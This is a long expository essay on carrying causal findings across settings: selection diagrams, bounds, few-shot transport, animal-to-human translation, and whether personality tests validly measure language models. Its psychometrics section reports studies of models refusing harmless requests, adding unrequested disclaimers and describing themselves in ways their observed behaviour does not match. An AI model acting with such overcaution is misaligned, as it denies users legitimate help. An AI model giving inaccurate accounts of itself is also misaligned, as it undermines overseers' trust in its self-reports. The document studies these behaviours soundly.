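Researchers disagree about whether data can reveal a selection diagram. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) treats the setting as one more variable, pools the data, and applies ordinary methods for learning causal diagrams, which it says can learn a selection diagram. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, say that data cannot identify one, because the S-nodes cannot be told apart. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since the earlier one claims to learn only "features of" the diagram. Li, Jaber and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Observational and Interventional Data Across Multiple Environments*, give a method that combines experiments and observations from several settings, and prove that its conclusions are sound. Still, more than one diagram can fit the same data,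 as the two towns show.

Lelova and colleagues therefore skip the diagram and search directly for a set of variables Z to adjust for. Their method requires an experiment in the source and ordinary records from the target, with the same variables in both. A suitable Z has to meet two conditions. People with the same Z must respond alike in both populations, and nothing may confound treatment and outcome in the target once Z is fixed. Together these imply

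P(y|do(x), z) = P\*(y|x, z)

The left side comes from the source trial and the right side from the target's records, so the analyst can check whether they agree.

Suppose the second town runs a trial and the first town wants to use the result. Overall, 70% of treated people recover in the trial, compared with 58% in the first town's records. Within each age group, the recovery rates are the same in both towns, at 90% for the young and 50% for the old. The method would therefore choose age, provided both towns had recorded it.

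Lelova and colleagues score a candidate set by how well the target's records predict the trial's results, compared with a model that ignores those records. They start from even odds that the set is suitable and update them with Bayes' rule. They prove that the search can be limited to variables that directly help to predict the outcome, and that as the data grow, the probability approaches one for suitable sets and zero for all others. The proof assumes that the variables have discrete values and that confounding in the target never exactly cancels a difference between the populations.

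They tested the method on a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers, after altering the data so that no suitable set of variables existed. When the larger distortion affected 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set in all 20 runs, even with only 50 people in the trial. When it affected 15%, the method rejected the full set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 people and in only 10 of 20 with 1,000. A rival test designed for small subgroups succeeded in all 20 runs with 1,000 people. So a match on average can hide a sizeable group of people who respond differently.

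Lelova and colleagues' method returns no estimate if it finds no suitable set. This is safer than always giving a number, but it rules out the cases where transport is most useful. When an unmeasured factor confounds treatment and outcome in the target, the target's records are misleading and only the experiment can supply the effect. An analyst with a trustworthy selection diagram might still be able to transport that effect, but the method returns no estimate because it uses agreement with the target's records as its evidence.

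### Applying the methods to AI

When the weights of two language models are available, researchers can give both models the same inputs, as many as they like, and record every internal value. But these values normally follow exactly from the inputs, without the random noise that iSCAN relies on. Researchers also have little need to infer a mechanism from passive records, because they can set a component's inputs directly and see what it does.

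Deciding which components to compare is harder. The components of a base model correspond naturally to those of the assistant that developers make from it, because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Post-training also plausibly leaves many mechanisms nearly unchanged, though this isn't guaranteed. Two models trained separately have no such natural correspondence, so researchers have to match their components before any algorithm can compare them.

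Questions about training are harder still, because each data point is a whole training run rather than a prompt. Testing whether a training choice affects behaviour in the same way in small and frontier models would require many runs of both kinds. Small runs are cheap, but nobody has hundreds of frontier runs that differ in known ways.

Evolution and a training run have no shared set of variables. A researcher could match the genome to a network's weights or to the program that trains the network, and each choice would give different variables to compare. An algorithm for detecting mechanism shifts takes those variables as given, so it cannot detect a wrong match.

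## What can be concluded when it is not known which mechanisms differ?

An analyst who knows nothing about how the source and target differ has to put an S-node on every variable, and the source experiment then contributes nothing to conclusions about the target. Few people accept this in practice. A doctor who reads that a treatment worked in another country will usually take that as some reason to expect it to work in her own, although she has never compared the mechanisms in the two countries. She may be right, but she needs some other basis for that expectation.

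### Limiting how much can differ

One substitute is a limit on how many people respond differently. Suppose a trial finds that 30% of patients recover with a treatment and 10% without it, an effect of 0.2. All but a fraction e of the target population respond, on average, as the trial's patients did, and nobody knows anything about the rest. At best, everyone in the unknown group recovers with the treatment and no one recovers without it, which is an effect of +1. At worst it is the other way round, and the effect is −1. The effect in the target therefore lies within

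0.2(1 − e) ± e

If e is 0.1, the effect is between 0.08 and 0.28, so the treatment helps on average. Once e exceeds one sixth, the interval includes negative values, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

One easily obtained fact about the target, its untreated recovery rate, can narrow this range a lot. Suppose nobody there has had the treatment yet, and records show that 10% recover. The unknown group must then also have an untreated recovery rate of 10%, because the others do and the overall rate is 10%. The treatment can prevent recovery only in people who would have recovered without it, so the worst possible effect in the unknown group is −0.1 instead of −1. The effect in the target now lies between 0.2 − 0.3e and 0.2 + 0.7e. At e = 0.1 that is 0.17 to 0.27, and the treatment helps on average as long as e is below two thirds.

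Someone still has to choose a value for e, and an analyst who knows nothing has to set it to 1. It is often more useful to work backwards and report the value of e at which the conclusion fails. A doctor can assess the claim that "the treatment helps unless more than a sixth of these patients respond in some unknown way" much more easily than she can judge whether the mechanism for recovery is exactly the same in both countries.

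### Partial transportability

The general theory of such limits is called partial transportability. When an effect is not transportable, its bounds are the smallest and largest values it takes across all models that fit the diagram and the data. In the earlier example of two cities where half the people have a hidden trait, the data left open whether giving everyone in New York the drug would lead to 100% recovery or 50%. Half the people in New York already choose the drug, and all of them recover, so recovery can't fall below 50%. The two explanations therefore give the upper and lower bounds.

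*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general way to compute such bounds from source data and a selection diagram. The hidden causes could be anything, but it is still possible to search through every model that fits if the observed variables have only a few possible values, because there are then only a few ways to respond. With a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, for example, there are four types of patient: those who recover in any case, those who never recover, those who recover only with the treatment and those who recover only without it. However complicated the hidden causes are, the search only has to cover how common each type is and how the types relate to who gets treated.

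The method looks for the mix of types that gives the highest value in the target. The mix has to reproduce the source data, and if a variable has no S-node, each of its types must be as common in the target as in the source. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting upper limit is tight, meaning no lower limit would be correct. For larger problems, they replace the list of types with neural networks and search by gradient descent.

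Their examples bound the error of a prediction program, not the effect of a treatment. One program relies partly on a variable whose mechanism may differ between settings. It is wrong in only 1% and 4% of cases in the two sources, but in about 90% of cases in the worst target that the diagram allows. Another program uses only a variable that mostly copies the outcome, through a mechanism that has no S-node. It is wrong in 3% and 5% of cases in the sources, and in about 5% in its worst target. Someone who compared the two programs only in the sources would probably choose the first, even though its worst-case error is much higher.

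The bounds are reliable only if the diagram is correct, including where the analyst left off S-nodes. Partial transportability therefore helps analysts who know which mechanisms may differ but have no transport formula. It does little for those who don't know, because they would have to put an S-node on every variable, and any bounds would then come from the target's own data.

The latest extensions keep this requirement. Felekis and colleagues add a limit on how far each differing mechanism can shift, which works much like e. This lets them give an interval for the target effect without any data from the target. Correctly specifying the direction of the shift as well can make the interval several times narrower. In their tests, the intervals contained the true effect as long as the limit was large enough to cover the real shift. A limit that is too low gives a narrow interval that may not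 contain the true effect.

A wide interval can be enough for a decision. In the trial example with e = 0.1, between 27% and 37% of the target would recover with the treatment and between 9% and 19% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so there is no need to try both options. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, apply this idea to an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions in a new setting. They note that the best action in the source may not be the best in the target. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, correct parts of that work and use bounds from source data to rule out actions before the agent tries them. Their guarantee holds only if the bounds are valid, which again depends on the diagram.

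### Knowing how the treatment acts

People can sometimes predict an effect with confidence even when they know very little about how two populations differ. Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, illustrates this with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Russia, 1% of people who do not play die during the year, compared with 18% of those who play once. In Norway nobody plays, and 0.5% die. The problem is to predict the death rate in Norway if everyone there played once.

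There are several ways to express the size of the effect in Russia, and each gives a different prediction for Norway.

| What stays the same | Value in Russia | Predicted deaths in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio: the risk of death with the game divided by the risk without it | 18 | 9% |
| Odds ratio: the same, with odds in place of risks | 21.7 | 9.8% |
| Survival ratio: the chance of survival with the game divided by the chance without it | about 5/6 | 17.1% |
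| Risk difference: the added risk of death | 17 points | 17.5% |

Anyone who knows how a revolver works will expect about 17%. Five of the six chambers are empty, so five sixths of the people who would otherwise have survived the year will survive the game too. The survival ratio depends on the number of empty chambers, which is the same in both countries, whereas the risk ratio of 18 is so high only because few Russians in the trial would have died anyway.

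Huitfeldt argues that selection diagrams can't make use of this. Russians and Norwegians die of many different things at different rates, so death needs an S-node, and the analyst would have to measure every cause of death that differs. He thinks this approach throws "the baby out with the bathwater". His other example is a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease in men. To conclude from a selection diagram that it has no effect in women either, researchers would have to know and measure all the causes of heart disease that differ between the sexes. (They could also draw the diagram with no arrow from homeopathy to heart disease, but then they would have assumed the answer.)

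The choice of measure also matters when prescribing drugs. Suppose 1% of people on a placebo have an allergic reaction within a year, compared with 2% of people on a new drug. A patient with a peanut allergy already has a 10% risk. A doctor who carries over the risk ratio of 2 will expect a 20% risk on the drug, while one who carries over the survival ratio will expect 10.9%. Huitfeldt considers the 20% prediction insane, because the drug presumably affects the roughly 1% of people who are sensitive to it, and a peanut allergy doesn't make someone more likely to be one of them.

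Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, accept that a standard selection diagram gives no answer here. Their reply is that the analyst can add what people know about the form of the outcome's function. In their version, 1% of people in Los Angeles die without the game and 17.5% with it, while 5% of New Yorkers die without it. They split the causes of death in two. H stands for health and everything else that kills people, and B for bad luck in the game. With X for playing and Y for death,

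Y = H or (X and B)

The S-node now points only to H. B has none, which asserts that revolvers have the same number of chambers in both cities. Cinelli and Pearl also assume that H and B are independent. The share of people whom the game kills, among those who would otherwise have lived, is then the same in both cities:

(17.5% − 1%) / 99% = 1/6

In New York, 5% would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95%, so 20.8% would die.

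This calculation assumes that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, which is safe for Russian roulette but not for every treatment. If the analyst drops this assumption but still assumes that the share of people killed and the share saved are each the same in both cities, New York's death rate is between 16.8% and 20.8%. A second trial would narrow this range to one number. If a trial in Chicago found that 10% die without the game and 25% with it, the two trials would give two equations for the two shares, and the only solution would be that the game kills a sixth and saves nobody.

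A second trial can also show that an assumption is false. If Chicago's death rate without the game were 5% instead of 10%, the equations would have no solution with both shares between 0 and 1. The shares then could not be the same in both cities, and the analyst would know not to use this method to carry the result to New York.

Cinelli and Pearl tried the method on three trials of vitamin A for young children. About 98.9% of untreated children survived the trial in Aceh, Indonesia, compared with 95.4% in West Java. From the Aceh trial and West Java's untreated survival rate, they predicted that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive. The actual figure was 96.8%. They then used both Indonesian trials to predict, correctly, that 98.9% of treated children in Sarlahi, Nepal, would survive.

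The West Java prediction amounts to assuming that vitamin A prevents the same share of deaths everywhere, about 27% in the Aceh trial. The risk ratio for death is therefore the right measure to carry over here. It gave an absurd answer for Russian roulette because the game kills people who would have lived, whereas vitamin A saves people who would have died. An analyst has to know which of these a treatment does before choosing a measure, and can't learn it from the trial's numbers alone.

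Cinelli and Pearl acknowledge that the vitamin A model also has a clear weakness, because it assumes that children die only of diseases that vitamin A could in principle affect, such as measles and diarrhoea. In regions where many children die of other causes, vitamin A will prevent a smaller share of deaths, so Cinelli and Pearl advise caution about applying the result there.

In a post announcing the reply, Pearl (2019) called selection diagrams "indispensable" for problems like these. Huitfeldt was right about the standard diagrams, and Cinelli and Pearl were right that a structural model can represent the missing information. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about notation. Both approaches greatly reduce what must be known, since nobody has to list the causes of death in Norway. But someone has to know how the treatment acts, and that this part of the mechanism is the same in both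 places. Huitfeldt notes that drunk players may miss more often, so it matters whether Russians drink more when they play. Cinelli and Pearl say in a footnote that they do not deal with how scientists acquire such knowledge. That hardly matters for a revolver, but when nobody understands how a system works, there is no good reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

### A little data from the target

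An analyst who does not know which mechanisms differ can sometimes use a small sample from the target to choose between predictors. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) study this approach in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*. In the simplest case, the analyst trains one predictor on the source data pooled with half of the target sample, as if the mechanism were the same, and another on that half alone. The analyst then tests both on the remaining half and keeps the better one. This does almost as well as knowing in advance whether the mechanism is shared, with an added error at most of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of target examples.

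The same idea can handle differences that a simple comparison would miss. In one example, the outcome in the source is the first variable minus the second, plus noise, while in the target it is the third minus the second. Both settings use subtraction, but no set of variables predicts the outcome in the same way in both. The method tries every way of matching the variables, which produces at most 98 candidate predictors, and uses the target sample to choose among them.

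The method can also assemble a target mechanism from several source mechanisms. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used a source that contained basic arithmetic operations and a target that computed the greatest common divisor of two digits by Euclid's algorithm. This computation requires a chain of source operations (maximum, minimum and remainder) because no single one is enough. The target examples included the intermediate steps. With about 20 of them, the method predicted almost as well as a version given the full structure, while a predictor trained only on the target still predicted less well after 1,000.

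Few-shot transport fails, or gains little, in three situations. The first is when the target contains a mechanism that the source lacks. When the researchers made the target's last step a multiplication, which the source did not have, their method did only as well as training on the target alone. Pooling all the data did much worse.

A long chain is also a problem, because the number of target examples required grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. The length of the chain depends on what the source contains. If the source has a remainder operation, for example, finding a common divisor takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the range of numbers. If it has only subtraction, the number of steps is proportional to the range itself, and the source is of little use.

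The third difficulty is hidden common causes. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give a case in which the outcome has the same mechanism in two settings, but its probability given the same observation is 34% in one and 6% in the other. The source data then provide only bounds, which a moderate amount of target data makes redundant.

All these results are about prediction. An analyst can learn about a treatment effect in this way only if some people in the target have had the treatment. Those people must also have been chosen at random, unless the analyst can rule out hidden common causes. A small pilot trial meets both conditions but is imprecise. With 50 patients in each group, it would estimate the effect in the earlier example to within about 15 percentage points. It would probably reveal serious harm, but it couldn't distinguish an effect of 20 points from one of 10. A pilot is also impossible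 if the target does not exist yet.

### Assuming similarity by default

Most people who carry a finding to a new setting assume that it holds there unless they see a reason why it would not. Steel calls this simple induction, and in *Across the Boundaries* he discusses it as a rival to comparative process tracing, his method of comparing source and target only at the stages likely to differ. The rule applies to related populations unless there is a specific reason to expect a difference. Steel objects that it does not specify which populations are related or what counts as a reason.

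Rats and mice are both related to people, but simple induction from rats implies that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, while simple induction from mice implies that it does not. If this conflict counts as a reason for doubt, simple induction no longer applies and the researcher is no closer to an answer. Campbell and Stanley's assumption that nature is "sticky" has the same problem, because someone has to decide which kinds of closeness matter.

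Simple induction works where people already know a great deal. Nobody repeats a painkiller trial in every town, because doctors know that bodies differ little between towns in the ways that matter for painkillers. The default assumption that a finding carries over therefore rests on unstated knowledge of mechanisms.

In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010), the philosopher Francesco Guala praised Steel's method but suggested that some extrapolations need no process tracing. The American radio-frequency auctions of the 1990s, which Guala had studied, show one way this can happen. Economists tested auction rules in the laboratory, and the government could then run the real auction under the rules that had worked. The designers could make the target resemble the source instead of asking whether it already did. In a selection diagram, replacing the target's mechanism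 with the source's removes an S-node.

This is a good option for whoever controls the target, but it covers only the parts they control. The government could choose the auction's rules but not how telephone companies with billions at stake would behave under them, so extrapolating that behavior from student volunteers still needed support.

The philosopher Julian Reiss (2019) argues in *Against External Validity* that researchers should begin with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would support it, rather than begin with an experimental result and ask how far it extends. An experiment on another system may be part of that evidence, or it may be irrelevant.

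This advice is sound because someone who starts from the source tends to treat its result as the default and wait for objections, which is simple induction again. A researcher who starts by asking about bed nets in one particular region will ask early on what people there would do with a free net. But Reiss's approach doesn't remove the problem when the decisive experiment is impossible in the target. A researcher who begins with the hypothesis that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in people will soon want to use the rat studies, and must then explain why rats are relevant.

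### Track records

Researchers might also trust a source system because earlier findings from it held in the target system. If findings in animals usually held in people, a researcher could rely on the next finding without knowing why they held, much as one can rely on a thermometer without understanding how it works.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent attempt to measure how often medical findings in animals carry over to people. It pooled reviews from many fields and found that about 50% of treatments tested in animals went on to some study in people, 40% to a randomised trial and 5% to regulatory approval. For treatments tested in both, positive results in animals and people agreed 86% of the time.

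Both figures are easy to misread. Many treatments fail to win approval for reasons other than a difference between species, such as cost, side effects or a company's change of plan, and half of them were never tested in people. The 86% covers only treatments that somebody thought promising enough to test in people. It also needs a comparison, because if 86% of published trials had positive results regardless of what happened in the animals, the agreement would be no evidence that animal studies predict human results.

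Older studies show the same gap between the two kinds of figure. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes an analysis of 101 articles that reported promising new treatments on the basis of animal data. Researchers had tested only 16 of these treatments in clinical trials, and 12 had succeeded. That is a success rate of 75% among the tested treatments and 12% among all of them. Another study in the same review compared six treatments in animals and people and found that the results agreed for three.

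Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, complain that the commonly cited success rate of about 20% mixes up entering a trial with winning approval. *The 5% Problem* (2026) finds no consensus in how researchers have responded to the 5% figure. Some defend animal studies as essential in certain fields, while others take the figure as confirmation that the whole approach is no longer useful. More counting is unlikely to settle this, since the two camps disagree about what a success would be.

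Even an undisputed record would be an average over many treatments and diseases. A researcher with a particular drug wants the rate for similar drugs, and has to decide which similarities matter. The antibody TGN1412 belonged both to the class of drugs that monkeys tolerate at high doses and to the class that act on a receptor found on different cells in monkeys and in people. The second class was the relevant one, but researchers understood this only after they had investigated the mechanism.

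A track record is much less useful when the target is of a new kind. The record of animal studies consists of past cases with the same sort of source and the same target, human beings. A new kind of target has no such past cases. One could borrow the record of another pair of systems, but this assumes that the new pair resembles the old one in whatever made findings carry over reliably. Supporting that assumption requires the knowledge of mechanisms that the record was meant to replace.

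If people can run even a few experiments on the new target, they can start their own record of how often findings from the source hold there. They might test ten findings that are easy to check, and use the number that hold to decide how much to trust an eleventh. This is reasonable if the eleventh resembles the other ten, but risky if it is too dangerous or expensive to check, because such findings may well depend on different mechanisms from the ones that are easy to check.

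### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting it

An unreliable source system can still be worth consulting, because it may suggest what to test. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, including a loose analogy. If it will next be tested in the target, it does not matter much how alike the two systems are, because a bad analogy only wastes a test.

A finding in one system supports a hypothesis about another only if the finding would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. Suppose that 5 of every 100 candidate drugs work in people, and that animal tests are positive for 80% of the drugs that work and 40% of those that don't. Out of 100 candidates, 4 that work and 38 that don't would pass the animal test, so a drug that passes has about a 10% chance of working. That is nearly double its chance before the test, which may justify a trial, but the drug will still probably fail. If 80%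 of the drugs that don't work also passed, a positive result would leave the chance at 5% and provide no support, however closely the animals resembled the patients.

The 40% figure matters most here, and it comes from testing many drugs in both animals and people. Without such a record, people have to use their knowledge of what the two systems share to estimate how often findings from one will be wrong about the other. Someone with neither the record nor that knowledge can still get ideas from the source system, but has no basis for saying how much its findings raise the probability that those ideas are true.

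## Do psychological tests made for people measure the same thing in language models?

Psychologists use personality tests because the scores help predict how people will behave. If this also held for language models, a developer could use a questionnaire to help predict how a model would act in untested situations. In a selection diagram, a trait such as agreeableness would be a variable in both systems, measured by the test score. The developer would have to know that the score reflects the same trait in a model as in a person, or at least how the relation between score and trait differs.

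### How psychologists calibrate a test

Most personality tests that researchers give to language models measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A typical test is a list of statements, called items, and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them.

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes how psychologists turn such a list into a measuring instrument. They start with a theory of which traits exist and write items that should reflect each one. They give the items to a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They then use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and check whether those groups match the traits. They replace items that don't fit and try again. They score individuals only after these steps, and only individuals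 from that population.

The calibration estimates two numbers for each item i:

X_i = a_i + l_i · trait + error

Here X_i is the answer, a_i is the answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait, and the loading l_i is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. If the loading is zero, the answer gives no information about the trait.

A test has measurement invariance between groups if respondents with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues take the formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

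F(X | trait = y, group) = F(X | trait = y)

where F is the distribution of the answers. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings are equal.

Invariance is much like a missing S-node. In the diagram behind a personality test, an arrow runs from the trait to the answers. If the test is invariant across groups, the answers need no S-node, although the trait may have one, since one group can be more extraverted than another. Similarly, New Yorkers can be older than Angelenos while people of the same age respond alike to a treatment in both cities. Chen and colleagues had to assume this kind of invariance when they looked for mechanisms that differ between men and women in a personality questionnaire.

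But a census can record age, whereas nobody observes extraversion directly. Researchers can't pick out a person and a model that are equally extraverted and compare their answers, so they have to infer how the trait relates to the answers from how the answers vary together. The model may also have no such trait, in which case the two systems don't even have the same variables.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item test 100 times and treated the results like answers from 100 people. One item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", had a loading of .60 on openness in a human sample. In GPT-4, it loaded .25 on openness and about the same on neuroticism. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers to the item that the trait explains, so openness explained 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4.

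This is weak evidence on its own, because it concerns one item and an old model. The 100 runs also differ only through random sampling of the model's words, and there is little reason to expect that variation to resemble the differences between 100 people. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but add that invariance also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as by telling the model to answer as various characters.

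### Why a normal average proves little

Many studies skip the calibration and report only that a model's average scores are close to human ones. A model can get such averages even if it ignores the items. Test designers usually reverse some items, so that agreement counts against the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. On a five-point scale, an answer of x to a reversed item counts as 6 − x.

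Suppose a model always answers 4. It scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, so it averages 3 if half the items are reversed. A model that always answers 1 would also average 3. In a human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so either model's scores would look fairly ordinary for a person.

Comparing the two halves of the test exposes the problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with a 300-item Big Five test, using 56 language models and answers from 20,993 people. They assume that each respondent has a trait level t and a bias b towards one end of the scale. Before any reversal of scores, the average answers are

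ordinary items: t + b

reversed items: 6 − t + b

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who average high on the ordinary items will average low on the reversed ones, so the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages will rise together and the correlation will be positive.

| Trait | Correlation in models | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
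| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

In this model, the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation. That gives 81–90% for language models and 9–16% for people.

In *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite these figures as shares of the variance in responses. More exactly, they are shares of the differences between respondents. If all models had nearly the same personality, bias would account for most of the differences between them even if the content of the items affected every model's answers. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. A fixed preference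 for one end of the scale could not produce that pattern on a balanced test, so the content of the items must have some effect.

The models in the study were also mostly small. Forty-six of the 56 were open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Five of the 56 gave the same number for every item, but the correlations were still between +.55 and +.74 without them. The ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was roughly twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but newer models may well do better on this problem.

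A preference for one end of the scale can by itself give models a high Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often cite as a reason to trust a test. Alpha is close to 1 when the answers to a test's items go together. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, bringing the total to 29. On tests with few or no reversed items, alpha for the models was between .85 and .96, which would normally count as excellent. On balanced tests, it fell to around zero or below. Across the 29 tests, the share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with how well the models' answers went together, compared with −.41 in people.

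Nobody knows where this bias comes from. Some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, though one might expect post-training to make models too agreeable.

Such a bias could affect the scores in *GYROval*. Each item offers two reasonable courses of action, and the score is how often a model picks the one that expresses a given value. Didenko and colleagues could identify that option automatically in 141 items, and it came second in 129 of them. They always presented the options in the same order, so a model that tends to choose the second option would appear to hold those values. They report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the details of the pilot no longer exist. They plan to repeat part of the test with the order reversed.

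### Comparing scores with behaviour

A test with an imperfect scale could still be useful if its scores predicted what models do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) checked this for standard tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models, pairing each test with a task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users whose profiles differed only in race, and the researchers measured whether the models sent white users to better-off areas. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

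The scores were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the items, but not when they reversed the order of the answer options. With the order reversed, one small model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

Scores on the tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). But the scores did not match behaviour. Correlations between test and task were at most weakly positive, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that behaved worse tended to get better scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

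Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, post-training changes the model's answers to test items without changing its behaviour to match, and the causal diagram needs an S-node on the answers.

Each test in the study had only one task, and counting stereotyped words measures sexism only roughly. With so few models, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about .5 in either direction, so even the expected links between the tests are uncertain. The study gives good reason to distrust a low sexism score, but it does not establish that low scores generally go with worse behaviour.

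### A questionnaire written for language models

These failures might arise because the tests ask about the wrong things. It is unclear what "I like to go to parties" could mean for a language model. If the use of human concepts were the only problem, a questionnaire about things that models do should work better.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire for language models. Its 300 items concern behaviour such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily with users and adding unrequested disclaimers. There are 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-scored, and 60 short scenarios with four options each. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

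Contreras derived the traits from the responses instead of choosing them in advance. Factor analysis of half the runs produced five factors, which together used 100 of the statements. The same factors appeared in the other half, and alpha was at least .93 for each. They did not correspond to the Big Five. The questionnaire was reliable by the usual internal checks, although some standard measures of fit were poor and one factor, verbosity, depended heavily on including OpenAI's models.

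To compare this with behaviour, he then had each model respond five times to each of 20 ordinary prompts, which gave 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five factors, and three AI models rated all of them, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models.

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
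|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

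Human and AI raters agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the human ratings would have limited even a perfect questionnaire to correlations between .55 and .78, still far above .09.

Guardedness is the most informative case because observers judged it most consistently. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it much more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

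Verbosity did best, though its confidence interval also includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer responses. For responsiveness, self-descriptions matched the AI ratings much better than the human ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI raters might have concluded that it worked for responsiveness.

This questionnaire asked about the behaviour of language models and still mostly failed to predict it, so borrowed human concepts can't be the whole problem. They may still fit models badly. Personality tests are based on the theory that a trait causes both the answers and the behaviour. Contreras suggests that post-training may instead teach a model to describe itself as a certain kind of assistant without making its behaviour match. In that case, the model's score would not predict its behaviour.

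The rating format may be part of the problem. Contreras found that statements and scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from another project, in which a values questionnaire and free-text responses to situations had a median correlation of .04 within the same model.

Contreras's study used 25 models, several from the same families, but he calculates that about 50 would be needed to detect a true correlation of .40 reliably. Twenty prompts may also be too few for every tendency to appear. He did not give people an equivalent test, so the study does not show how much better human self-descriptions would have done under the same conditions.

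### Tests of a model playing a role

The strongest evidence for the tests comes from research that gives a model a character to play. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five tests and 11 related ones. They repeated each test with 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies, with details such as a fondness for remodelling homes.

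They required consistent answers, and a trait's score on one Big Five test had to correlate with the same trait's score on the other test much more strongly than with other traits. The scores also had to relate to the 11 other tests at least as strongly as they do in people. Jung and colleagues count eight of the 18 models as having high reliability and validity. Larger models trained to follow instructions did best, and Contreras puts their correlations at about .80 to .90. A preference for one end of the scale can't easily explain these results, because it largely cancels out in the scores of a balanced test.

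Serapio-García and colleagues also used 104 adjectives to set each trait at one of nine levels. The test scores changed as intended, and so did the social media posts the models wrote.

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) did something similar with the MMPI, a test of 567 true-or-false statements used to assess personality and mental disorders. They gave models 100 short biographies and added descriptions that should raise or lower scores on a particular scale, such as depression or anger. In large models trained to follow instructions, scores moved in the expected direction 98–100% of the time for strong descriptions and 95–97% for opposite ones. Alpha was mostly around .8, similar to that in people. The MMPI's built-in checks for careless answering also worked, flagging a model that answered "true" 96% of the time.

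Vasiliuk and colleagues' results support the claim that the MMPI can detect which role a language model is playing, which is narrower than their conclusion that the test is a valid measure of models' personality traits. A model told that it has no illusions about success needs only to understand that sentence to answer the depression items gloomily. The researchers also had to calculate average scores from 41 language models because the human averages were too different, so a score of 50 means "like the average model" and cannot be compared with a person's score.

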